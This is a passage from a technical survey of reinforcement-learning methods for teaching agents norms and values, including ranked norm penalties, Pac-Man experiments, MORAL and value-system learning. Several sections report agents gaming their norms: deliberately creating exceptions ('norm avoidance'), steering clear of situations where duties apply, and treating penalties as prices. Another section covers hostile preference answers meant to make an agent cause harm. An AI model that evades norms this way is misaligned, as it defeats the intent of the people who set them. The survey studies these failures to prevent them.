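By the main theorem, any policy that does as well as possible on every norm at once minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. Such a policy exists if every state has at least one action that is best for all the norms, a condition that rules out dilemmas. Ranking the norms makes this condition unnecessary, because a prioritised compliance policy always exists and every policy that is optimal under the calculated weights is one. This is an advance on the guarantee for ethical rewards, which required a policy with no violations.

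Because violations are discounted, later ones count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation after ten steps counts as 0.35 and one after eleven steps as 0.31, so the two together count for less than one immediate violation. Under the theorem, a policy that postpones violations can therefore rank above one that commits fewer of them sooner. The guarantee also depends on the agent finding the optimum and the program recognising the relevant facts, such as whether a square is dangerous.

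In the first case study, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to keep out of dangerous areas. It could not reach the market without crossing a dangerous area. With only the second norm in force, it circled near home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market in time, and avoided the second area even though the route through it offered more resources.

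The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty. This is probably because the merchant already earns money by reaching the market and needs only a small extra incentive. The penalties make up the difference between what the task rewards and what the ranking requires, so they are valid only for that task and do not measure how much each norm matters.

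The second case study repeated the contrary-to-duty example and produced the same behaviour with penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the values the group had earlier set by hand. In the third, a norm with a penalty of 88.1 forbade cutting wood, but after 15 steps the merchant was allowed to cut wood if it had none. It passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and left the remaining trees alone.

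The third case shows how the method handles changes in the norms. The agent learns a separate table of expected violations for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to 0 and restore it later. As with a new ranking of values, the designer may have to solve the linear programme again but can reuse the convex coverage set. However, the expected violations in these tables are based on the agent continuing to behave as it did under the old norms. Choosing actions from the tables after a norm lapses should improve on the old behaviour, but may not produce the best behaviour under the new norms.

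The calculation is demanding, taking about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory to find the two penalties in the first case study. Like the calculation for ethical rewards, it needs a model of the environment, although the merchant learns without one.

### Norms for neural networks

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler adapt restraining bolts to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of values. They test two standard algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The network receives the states of the automata along with either a list of the game's features or its images.

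The researchers returned to a single combined reward because they knew of no standard software for deep learning with several objectives. They could not compute the convex coverage set, so they searched for penalties by sampling. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties, trained five policies with each, and scored the results. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so training every policy for that long would take around 2,500 core-hours per set of norms.

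The score also makes the ranking less strict. It is the average game score, scaled to a maximum of 1, plus a weighted sum of the compliance with each norm, where 1 means no violations. A norm of rank k has weight b^k, and a higher k means a more important norm. A very large b reproduces the strict ranking. The group chose b = 10 so that a large improvement on a minor norm could outweigh a slight loss on a major one.

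The environment was a larger Pac-Man maze with 55 pellets and two ghosts. One norm forbade eating ghosts, and a higher-ranked norm required Pac-Man to eat one before its score reached 100. The best compromise was to eat exactly one ghost. The figures are averages over 20 separately trained policies, each playing 10,000 games.

| Norms in force | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which Pac-Man reached 100 points without eating a ghost | Games won | Average score |
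|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | not applicable | 89% | 839 |
| Both | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Both | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |

PPO came close to the ideal, but DQN failed badly. When the group added a contrary-to-duty norm that Pac-Man must stand still for a turn after eating a ghost, both algorithms almost always obeyed it. PPO did less well when it was permitted to eat blue ghosts, eating 60% fewer of them than it had without any norms. The group suspects that PPO could not tell the two ghosts apart. Agents that learnt from images managed the simple norms but not the conflicting ones, probably because the penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the missed opportunity.

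PPO averaged 0.005 violations per game of the ban on eating ghosts, clearly fewer than the 0.06 and 0.19 of two earlier methods that rely on a planner and a hand-built model of the game. When eating blue ghosts was permitted, the results were about level. The group also ran its search on the merchant game, where the penalties it found differed from those given by the exact calculation but led to the same behaviour. This is some reassurance about the search, but it doesn't guarantee the results in the larger maze.

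### Creating one's own exceptions

An agent can obey every norm and still defeat the norms' purpose. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (University of Luxembourg), Alcaraz (2026) describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent deliberately triggers an exception so that it can do what the norm would otherwise forbid. For example, some people are thought to have adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed out for walks. In one of the thesis's examples, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It waits at a stop to collect extra passengers, falls behind schedule and then speeds to catch up.

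Alcaraz's remedy is to check whether the agent brought the exception about. The agent is responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Its first priority is to minimise violations, its second is to minimise departures from norms whose exceptions it is responsible for, and its last is to pursue its reward. Under this ranking, the tram leaves on time. A car may still drive on the pavement when an obstacle blocks the whole road, since it did not put the obstacle there.

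A second version also makes the car take a detour if one exists. A third accepts an exception that the agent created itself, if it did so while pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has drawn less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. If it drew less to leave some for its neighbours, the third version lets it buy.

Alcaraz compared these versions on six small cases. An agent that maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, and the three versions did so in four, five and six respectively. He devised the cases and decided what counted as correct, so the results show that the rules do what he intended in deterministic settings. The third version requires someone to label the legitimate goals, and it cannot distinguish a household that cares about its neighbours from one that uses them as a pretext. Alcaraz notes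 that two agents might trigger each other's exceptions, which his method would miss.

An agent can evade a norm more simply by keeping out of the situations in which it applies. His definition does not cover this, because it involves no exception. For example, the robot could avoid its duty to help by using streets where nobody walks. Something similar may have happened to DQN in the Pac-Man maze. In about half its games it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points, and so broke neither norm. Whether it was stalling or died early, penalties for violations gave it no reason to keep playing.

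### Whether a penalty is only a price

A motorist who can afford the fine may treat it as a parking fee. Similarly, an agent that learns norms from penalties learns how large each penalty is and will violate a norm whenever the gain is larger. A duty is supposed to rule out the violation regardless of the gain. Alcaraz makes the related complaint that some work on value alignment does not guarantee that an agent will keep to its principles when abandoning them brings a much larger reward.

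Calculating the weights answers the objection only for the environment used in the calculation. In the small merchant example, the penalty for cutting wood had to exceed 103 when each item sold for 100. If the market price doubled to 200, the penalty would have to exceed 156. A penalty set just above the old minimum, such as 104, would then be too small, and a merchant retrained at the new price would go back to cutting wood.

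An agent that applies the ranking directly does not have this weakness. It first discards every action that leads to more violations than necessary and compares task rewards only among the rest, so no market price can make it choose an avoidable violation. Neufeld's 2022 experiments included such an agent, and it behaved exactly like the weighted-sum agent, though the two would differ only if the rewards changed.

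Even a strict ranking allows some trade-offs, because it minimises the number of violations. A robot that ranks "break nothing" first will break one plate today if that prevents it from breaking two tomorrow (ignoring discounting). Many people think a duty forbids this too. Ranking norms above the task also does not stop the tram from making itself late so that it can speed, because speeding when late is not a violation. Contrary-to-duty norms do differ from prices, since a robot that breaks a plate must still tell the stallholder, whereas someone who has paid a price owes nothing more.

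The more serious difficulty with a strict ranking is risk. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Under a strict ranking, the car never leaves the garage, because every trip carries some chance of a collision and staying put carries none. In the Pac-Man experiments, moving closer to a strict ranking slightly improved compliance with the top norm but made compliance with the norm below it much worse.

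The paper's looser score deliberately reintroduces trade-offs. With b set to 10 and two ranked norms, one percentage point of compliance with the higher norm is worth ten points of compliance with the lower, or the whole range of game scores from zero to the maximum. The designer sets these trade-offs openly, and other people can dispute them. Some trade-off of this kind seems unavoidable for norms about harms that an agent can make less likely but never rule out. The case for strict ranking is much better when the agent can be sure of complying, as with the ban on cutting wood, because it then gives up only reward by obeying.

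## Learning norms from demonstrations and comparisons

A restraining bolt can only penalise violations that somebody has defined. People follow many norms they would struggle to define, such as how closely to walk behind a stranger. An agent can try to learn these norms from demonstrations, pairwise preferences or both. Two early methods used only records of behaviour.

### Copying what most people do

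Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, for example by stepping around a child or stopping for someone who is hurt. The designer of a shopping robot can therefore use recordings of people jogging or wandering about instead of recordings of ethical shopping.

Their method, ethics shaping, uses the recordings to estimate how likely a person is to take each action in each state, and compares this with the agent's current policy. If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a penalty for taking it. If people nearly always take an action and the agent is less likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a bonus for taking it. Otherwise its reward stays the same. The size of the penalty or bonus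 is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It equals the sum of P log(P/Q) over all outcomes, and is zero only when the two are identical.

In the first of three tests, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk, with 48,620 shortest routes to choose from. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one, and the task reward doesn't account for either effect. With ethics shaping, the robot comforted more babies than the simulated people had, because it planned its route in advance while they reacted only to babies next to them. In the two driving tests, the agent hit far fewer injured cats and rescued more elderly people stranded in traffic, with little change in collisions.

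The method treats common behaviour as right behaviour. If nearly all drivers speed, the agent gets a bonus for speeding. The method may also penalise a robot for using a safe manoeuvre that no person uses. In addition, the penalty weakens as the agent begins to comply, because the divergence between its policy and people's shrinks.

### Switching between two policies

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) train one policy to follow the norm and another to perform the task. Their Pac-Man agent must learn from 100 demonstrations not to eat ghosts, although the game awards 200 points for each ghost eaten. They use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the demonstrations, then train the norm-following policy on that reward. The task policy is trained on the ordinary game score.

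An "orchestrator" then picks one of the two policies at every step. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which option pays best in each situation, and it scores each choice by

λ(r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R).

Here r_C and r_R are the immediate rewards for the norm and the task, and V_C and V_R are the expected returns from the next state under the norm-following and task policies. The user sets λ, the weight on the norm.

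The task policy alone averaged 1,676 points per game, while the norm-following policy averaged 1,269 points and 0.03 ghosts eaten. The combined agent ate many ghosts with λ at 0.215 or below and almost none above 0.22, so users could not rely on λ to adjust its behaviour gradually. At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the norm-following policy only while Pac-Man could eat a scared ghost. The group preferred switching policies to adding rewards together because an observer can see which policy is in use at any moment.

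*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) cautions against calling the norm-following policy the moral one. The policy's learned reward also includes points for eating dots and winning, because the demonstrator was playing to win. The demonstrations showed that eating ghosts was wrong, but not how wrong it was compared with losing. The learned reward penalises eating a ghost about four times as heavily as losing the game, whereas the ratio was only 1.6 for the program that generated the demonstrations, if its penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost came on top of the usual 200-point reward.

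*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes extending the idea to an orchestrator that selects or blends policies based on virtues, overall welfare and explicit rules. An agent that only switches between policies can take only the actions that at least one of them recommends, so it may miss a compromise that a single policy trained on both aims would find.

### One reward function for each demonstrator

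Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, train such a policy in two stages. MORAL (multi-objective reinforced active learning) first learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator. A person then compares pairs of the agent's behaviours, and the answers determine how much weight each reward function gets. Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, the master's thesis behind the method, explains that the first stage uses demonstrations because people generally follow norms in daily life, even though they may be unable to demonstrate every goal.

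Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. MORAL uses a version of inverse reinforcement learning that rules out the zero reward by assuming that demonstrators favour trajectories (sequences of states and actions) with higher total rewards. Other things being equal, a trajectory whose total reward is one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. A reward of zero everywhere would then predict random behaviour, which the demonstrations contradict.

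The algorithm is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It trains an imitator, which has a policy π, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

The discriminator learns the function f, and the imitator receives a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Suppose exp f is 0.6 for stopping beside a fallen cyclist, and the imitator stops with probability 0.2. Then D is 0.75 and the imitator's reward is log 3, or about 1.1, so it learns to stop more often. When it stops with probability 0.6, D is 0.5, the reward is 0, and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the imitator from the demonstrator. MORAL keeps f as the learned reward.

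Researchers disagree about how far such a reward can be trusted in new circumstances. Fu and colleagues reported that their rewards were robust to changes in how the environment works. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learnt under one set of transition probabilities is not guaranteed to lead to the right policies under another. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that learning from two or more experts can solve the problem if they share a reward but act in sufficiently different environments. MORAL also has several demonstrators, but they have different rewards and share an environment, so this result does not apply to it.

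*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the limits on transfer to variance in training rather than to the adversarial method, and gets better results by using a different learning algorithm in the new environment. The problem is less severe in MORAL's experiments because the environment stays the same. But an agent that follows a mixture of rewards may still reach states that no demonstrator visited, where the learned rewards are little more than guesses.

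### From comparisons to weights

Write r(τ) for the vector of total rewards that a trajectory τ earns under the learned reward functions, with the task reward as an extra entry if there is one. For a vector of weights w, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ as

exp(w·r(τ₁)) / (exp(w·r(τ₁)) + exp(w·r(τ₂))),

where w·r is the weighted sum. The model allows for mistakes, which are most likely when the two sums are close. MORAL begins with a uniform prior over all non-negative weight vectors of length 1 or less. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every weight vector by the probability of that answer under those weights, then rescales so that the total is 1. The result is the posterior, the agent's updated belief about the weights.

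Suppose the delivery robot considers three weight vectors for parcels and help. A person compares a trajectory that returns (2, 0) with one that returns (0, 2) and prefers the second. Under the first weight vector in the table, the weighted sums are 1.6 and 0.4, so the probability of this answer is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 0.23.

| Weights (parcels, help) | Probability before | Probability of the answer | Probability after |
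|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The mean weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.39, 0.61), and the robot continues its training with these.

The size of the update depends on the scale of the rewards. If the returns had been (20, 0) and (0, 20), the probability of the answer under the first weights would have been about 1 in 160,000, and a single answer would have nearly ruled those weights out. To prevent this, Peschl and colleagues divide each learned reward by the size of the average return that its own imitator earns, so that a reward function doesn't gain influence just because its numbers are larger.

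Doubling every weight leaves the trade-off unchanged but describes a person who answers more consistently. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses a separate parameter for this consistency, so the weights describe only the trade-off.

### Choosing which behaviours to compare

People's time is limited, so MORAL looks for informative comparisons. It considers only pairs of trajectories that the agent produces during training, because searching every possible pair would take too long. From these, it chooses the pair that maximises the smaller of two expected probabilities: that the person will not prefer the first trajectory, and that they will not prefer the second. This is called volume removal, because it aims to eliminate as much of the posterior as possible whichever answer the person gives.

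The two quantities add up to 1, so the score is highest, at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. The comparison in the table scores 0.5, but so would a comparison between two identical trajectories, even though the answer would reveal nothing. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) shows that volume removal can produce pairs that people find almost indistinguishable.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) had already proposed a remedy, which is to maximise information gain, the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering. For identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0. For the comparison in the table, the person's average uncertainty is 0.85 bits, so the gain is 0.15 bits. MORAL could adopt this criterion without changing anything else. The change would probably matter more with real people than with the simulated people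 in MORAL's tests, who can tell any two trajectories apart.

### What the combined policy optimises

MORAL trains the agent for a while with the mean weights of its posterior, asks a person for a comparison, updates the posterior with the answer, and continues training with the new mean. This produces a single policy without computing a whole convex coverage set, but a person who later wants a different trade-off has to wait for more training.

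Each learned reward implies a distribution over trajectories, which describes how often a demonstrator with that reward would follow each one. Peschl and colleagues prove that if the weights add up to 1 and the agent gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied, the best policy is the one with the smallest weighted average of KL divergences from these distributions. This policy stays as close as possible to all the demonstrators at once, and closest to those with the most weight. In the proof, the terms for how the environment behaves cancel when the divergences are written out, leaving a constant minus the agent's own objective. The policy that maximises the objective therefore also minimises the weighted average.

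The theorem implies that behaviour every demonstrator avoids, such as breaking a shared norm, remains rare however the demonstrators are weighted. Suppose a robot makes a single choice between helping, cleaning and smashing a vase. One demonstrator chooses these with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and another with 9%, 90% and 1%. The closest policy multiplies their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results. With equal weights, the robot helps 49% of the time, cleans 49% of the time and smashes the vase less than 2% of the time. No other weights make smashing more likely.

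### Saving people and fighting a fire

The first experiment, Emergency, takes place on a six-by-six grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The agent has 75 steps and earns 0.1 for each step it spends at the extinguisher. This reward does not count saving people, so the agent learns that norm from 50 demonstrations. The simulated person always prefers the trajectory that saves more people or, if the numbers are equal, the one with more time at the extinguisher.

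Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which uses only comparisons to train a neural network that predicts a single reward.

| Method | Demonstrations | Task reward supplied | Comparisons | People saved (of 6) | Steps of fire-fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 50 | yes | 25 | 5.76 | 40.08 |
| Preferences alone | none | no | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.32 |

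MORAL used a fortieth as many comparisons as the other method, saved about as many people and spent over three times as long fighting the fire. However, MORAL had an advantage because it started with a reward for fire-fighting and another learnt from demonstrations of people being saved. It needed the comparisons only to balance these two rewards, whereas the other method had to learn both aims from comparisons. The experiment shows that existing demonstrations and task rewards can greatly reduce the number of questions a person has to answer, but it does not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the extra information.

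With as few as ten comparisons, MORAL consistently saved everyone, though it spent less time on the fire. The person's ranking was lexicographic, but a large enough weight on saving people can reproduce it in a problem this small.

### Parcels, people, dirt and vases

The second experiment, Delivery, has more aims to balance. The agent has 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid, too few to deliver parcels to all 12 places, help all 12 people and clean all 12 dirty tiles. The grid also has eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. The task reward covers only deliveries. One demonstrator helps people, another cleans, and both avoid the vases.

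The simulated person wants a particular ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, and prefers whichever trajectory comes closer to it. By repeating the training with different ratios, Peschl and colleagues obtained policies spread across the convex coverage set, from those that focus on one activity to those that mix all three. These results are encouraging because they were obtained even though the person's judgements do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. A weighted sum with positive weights always favours doing more of everything, but someone who wants a fixed ratio might prefer a trajectory that achieves less in the right proportions.

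MORAL cannot find a compromise that no weighted sum selects, such as (4, 4) in the opening example, no matter how many comparisons a person answers.

The comparisons do not cover vases, so an agent that learns only from them has no incentive to avoid breaking vases, however many comparisons it receives (the rival method had 5,000 in Delivery). MORAL can learn this norm because both demonstrators follow it. But the delivery reward does not depend on whether vases break, so the norm has less influence on the agent as that reward gains weight.

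### Hostile and mistaken answers

Someone might use the comparisons to teach the agent to do harm. Peschl and colleagues tested this with answers meant to make the agent break vases, but the agent left the vases intact because the demonstrators shared a norm against breaking them. Weights in MORAL cannot be negative, so no answer can turn a penalty for breaking a vase into a reward.

The protection has two gaps. The group left the delivery reward out of this test, and if it were included, hostile answers could shift the weight towards deliveries and make the agent careless, though still not destructive. The protection also fails if any demonstrator behaved unsafely. Suppose the second demonstrator in the earlier example smashed the vase 50% of the time, helped 5% of the time and cleaned 45% of the time. With equal weights, the robot would smash the vase about 15% of the time, and hostile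 answers could push this towards 50% by moving all the weight to that demonstrator. A designer would have to check every set of demonstrations, which is difficult if the point is to learn norms that nobody has written down.

Honest people also make mistakes, so the group tested MORAL with noisy answers too. Mistakes make the learned trade-off less accurate, but later answers can correct them because the model never assigns zero probability to any weights. If the person in the table answered the same question again and chose the other trajectory, the most probable weights after both answers would be (0.5, 0.5). The model handles careless people less well if they err as often on easy comparisons as on hard ones, because it treats a preference for a much worse trajectory as strong evidence.

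One person answers all the comparisons, so even honest and correct answers express only that person's preferences. The demonstrators supply the reward functions, but the person answering decides the final trade-off between them and can reduce a demonstrator's influence to almost nothing. Learning the values of a group is a separate problem.

### Norms that somebody had written down after all

The demonstrations and answers in MORAL's experiments were all synthetic. The demonstrator in Emergency was a program trained to save as many people as possible, so someone had already written the norm as a reward. The same is true of MORAL's two forerunners. Wu and Lin generated their "human" data from random walks with ethical rules added, and Noothigattu and colleagues trained their demonstrator with a large penalty for eating ghosts, then made it act at random 3% of the time. These experiments show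 that the methods can recover a norm that can be written in a line of code. They are weak evidence that the methods can learn norms people cannot articulate, which was the reason for using demonstrations.

Wu and Lin cite an objection by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz that inverse reinforcement learning cannot infer norms that depend on the past unless each state contains enough of the agent's history. MORAL's learned rewards depend only on the current state and action, so a rule such as "return what you borrowed" would require something like the memory that a restraining bolt's automaton provides.

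Later researchers have tested related methods on real people. In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) first train a policy on a reward supplied by the designer, then ask people to compare trajectories only where their input matters most. They used preferences from a user study to train an agent to move among people in a simulated environment. This is closer to practice than MORAL's tests, although people's preferences adjust a reward that a designer has already written.

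*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) infers weights for a robot's objectives from a demonstration, comparisons or instructions in ordinary language. The weights it inferred from a single human demonstration had a cosine similarity of 70.7% to those chosen by experts. This measure is 100% when two sets of weights are in the same proportions. With two objectives, equal weights would score 70.7% against the weights of someone who cared about only one of them, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. People also judged the resulting behaviour, which is a more direct test.

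### When neither behaviour is better

When comparing two behaviours, a person normally has to choose one or, at most, declare a tie. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the choice easier to interpret by attaching a set of weights for the objectives to each comparison. The person says which behaviour is better given those weights, and the agent learns a vector of rewards and a policy that can adapt to any weights. People must therefore judge by priorities that may not be their own.

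Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, instead let people say that two behaviours are incomparable. This is different from a tie, because someone who cannot choose between a fast, risky drive and a slow, safe one does not think the two are equally good on every objective. A common practice is to discard such answers, but they show where the objectives conflict.

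Their extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives each of the four possible answers a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The scores for preferring one behaviour or the other depend on the sum of the differences between the two behaviours across all objectives. The score for a tie is constant, and the score for "incomparable" rises as the differences become more uneven. In an example with two objectives, the model's constants are 1 for sensitivity to conflict, 0.5 for ties and 0 for the general tendency to call behaviours incomparable. If the first behaviour is better by 3 on both objectives, the model predicts a preference for it with a probability of 88%. If it is better by 3 on one and worse by 3 on the other, the probability of "incomparable" is 95%. In the second case, MORAL's model with equal weights would give each behaviour a 50% chance of being preferred and treat either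 answer as evidence about the weights.

Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they require can have a convex loss function, so training may not find the best solution. Their method also requires the number of objectives to be specified in advance. An agent that learns from such answers can find the Pareto-optimal policies, but someone must still choose among them, because "incomparable" doesn't indicate which of the conflicting objectives should take priority.

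## Learning from people whose values differ

MORAL lets one person decide the final trade-off, but a robot working in a town must deal with people who disagree. Two residents may mean different things by "safe", with one thinking of collisions and the other of startled pedestrians. Or they may agree on which behaviour is safe but disagree about how many late parcels to accept for it. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found both problems. Developers have to interpret abstract values in each new setting, and different groups make conflicting demands.

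An agent that confuses the meaning of a value with its importance will misread people's answers. If a resident doesn't mind a robot passing close to a child, she may care little about safety, or she may think the manoeuvre is safe. In the second case, lowering the weight on safety would be a mistake.

### Separating meaning from priority

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) learns what each value means separately from how much weight a person gives it. The paper represents a value's meaning, which it calls the value's grounding, as a reward function that scores behaviour on that value alone. A person's value system is a set of weights on these rewards.

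Their example is a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency has a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the slower motorway even though efficiency matters more to them. A lexicographic ordering with efficiency at the top would have chosen the city route.

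Like the weight on an ethical reward, these weights depend on the units. If the unit of fuel were twice as large, the same weights would give −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the motorway, and the driver would go through the city.

To learn the groundings, the algorithm needs experts to compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time and say how much better one is, as a number between 0 and 1. Saying only which is better would not be enough, because the agent has to weigh a loss of safety against a gain in speed. The number follows the Bradley-Terry formula, in which 0.5 means that the trajectories are equally good and 0.73 means that one scores a point higher. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a neural network fits these numbers perfectly, and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which does not affect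 how any weighted sum ranks the trajectories. Few people could give such exact numbers, so they suggest asking experts to rate each trajectory on a simple scale and converting the ratings.

The algorithm then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's weights from their behaviour. It computes a policy for its current estimate of the weights, counts how often that policy takes each action in each state, and adjusts the weights until the counts match the person's. This is much easier than inferring a whole reward function, because the algorithm only has to find one number for each value.

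The group tested the method on simulated agents in two environments. In Firefighters, the agent deals with a fire in a tall building and balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). In Roadworld, drivers cross a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm learnt the groundings from 10,000 comparisons per value in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. With these groundings and the agents' true weights, it ranked over 98% of random pairs of trajectories correctly in Firefighters and all of them in Roadworld.

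The algorithm also recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. In Roadworld it reproduced the drivers' routes but not always their weights. For one driver, whose weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads in this network also tend to use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time chooses much the same routes as one who wants to save fuel. The error is harmless as long as the same routes serve both aims, but if the city opened a fast road over a steep hill, the inferred weights might send this driver on a slower route to save fuel, which the driver does not care about.

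These are close to ideal conditions. The algorithm inferred the weights from each agent's exact policy, but a real application would have only a sample of someone's behaviour. The simulated agents also all understood each value in the same way. The group thinks this assumption is reasonable in fields such as medicine, where people broadly agree on what autonomy and beneficence involve, but less so in a multicultural society. Even "fairness" can mean either balanced give and take or an equal division of work.

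### Grouping people by their priorities

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents SVSL-P, an algorithm that sorts people into groups. It learns one reward vector that everybody shares, and a set of weights and a policy for each group. Learning a separate value system for every resident of a town would take a great deal of data, and many residents would have similar priorities.

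For each pair of trajectories, a person says which is better overall and which is better on each value, with ties allowed. The algorithm uses the answers about single values to learn a reward that captures each value's shared meaning, and the overall answers to learn how the person weights the values. It gives precedence to learning the meanings, because weights on badly learned rewards would be useless.

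It judges a grouping by two measures. Representativeness is the average share of people's overall preferences that their group's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the share of pairs that the two most similar groups rank differently, so it is low when two groups are nearly the same. The algorithm tries to minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

At the start of training, the algorithm estimates the rewards and groups from a fixed set of answers. The agent then acts in the environment, following the policy of a randomly chosen group at each step. At regular intervals, the algorithm asks a random sample of people about the agent's recent behaviour. It moves each person to the group whose weights best fit their answers, adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the new grouping, and rescores the agent's stored experience. Meanwhile, the policies continue to improve under the latest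 rewards.

The tests used two environments. One was a smaller version of Firefighters, with 15 simulated agents and five value systems, and the other was the car grid from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' work, with 28 agents and 14 value systems. The researchers compared SVSL-P with an earlier version that learns only from the fixed answers, and with PbMORL, the method from the previous section that attaches weights to each comparison. The last column of the table shows the largest loss, across the tested weightings, from using the groups' policies instead of the best available ones. Its scale differs between the environments.

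| Environment | Method | Overall preferences reproduced | Judgements on single values reproduced | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Fixed answers only | 91.5% | 85.9% | 46.7 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 92.2% | 89.2% | 1.2 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 96.8% | 95.9% | 0.2 |
| Car | Fixed answers only | 77.1% | 69.5% | 18.6 |
| Car | PbMORL | 89.0% | 76.1% | 1.8 |
| Car | SVSL-P | 90.8% | 83.9% | 1.5 |

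In the first row, a model that predicted 91.5% of the agents' preferences in Firefighters still produced useless policies, because training favours whatever behaviour the learned reward overrates, including behaviour that the fixed set of answers didn't cover. Asking about the agent's recent behaviour corrects such errors. High accuracy on a survey of people's values is therefore weak evidence that an agent trained on the survey will behave well.

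SVSL-P usually found four groups in Firefighters and between four and six in the car environment, so some agents shared a group with others whose priorities differed. Sometimes two groups with different weights got the same policy. On average, fewer than half of the groups' policies in Firefighters were exactly optimal, though most came close.

Representativeness is an average, so a small group is easy to overlook. If the algorithm got half of one agent's preferences wrong in a society of 28, representativeness would fall by less than 0.02. The experiments could not show how much this matters, because every value system had the same number of agents.

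### One reward for each teacher

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats each person's preferences as an objective. The system learns a separate reward model for each person, or "teacher", from that teacher's comparisons, then trains a set of policies that weight the teachers differently. The teachers are never asked about values, so the system does not have to assume that they mean the same thing by a value. However, the rewards show what each teacher likes but not why, so they do not reveal whether two teachers disagree about facts, meanings or priorities.

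LEMUR first explores with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that its first questions to the teachers cover varied behaviour. It then alternates between asking the teachers for comparisons and training the policies. After each round of questions, it rescores all stored experience with the updated reward models. The policies share this experience. In the group's tests, removing the sharing reduced performance more than removing either the rescoring or the initial exploration.

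The main tests used two simulated teachers with conflicting aims. In two of the environments, one teacher wanted a simulated robot to run fast and the other wanted it to move slowly and save energy. The others involved landing a spacecraft and closing a drawer. Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with five methods:

- a "utilitarian" agent that maximises the average of the teachers' learned rewards
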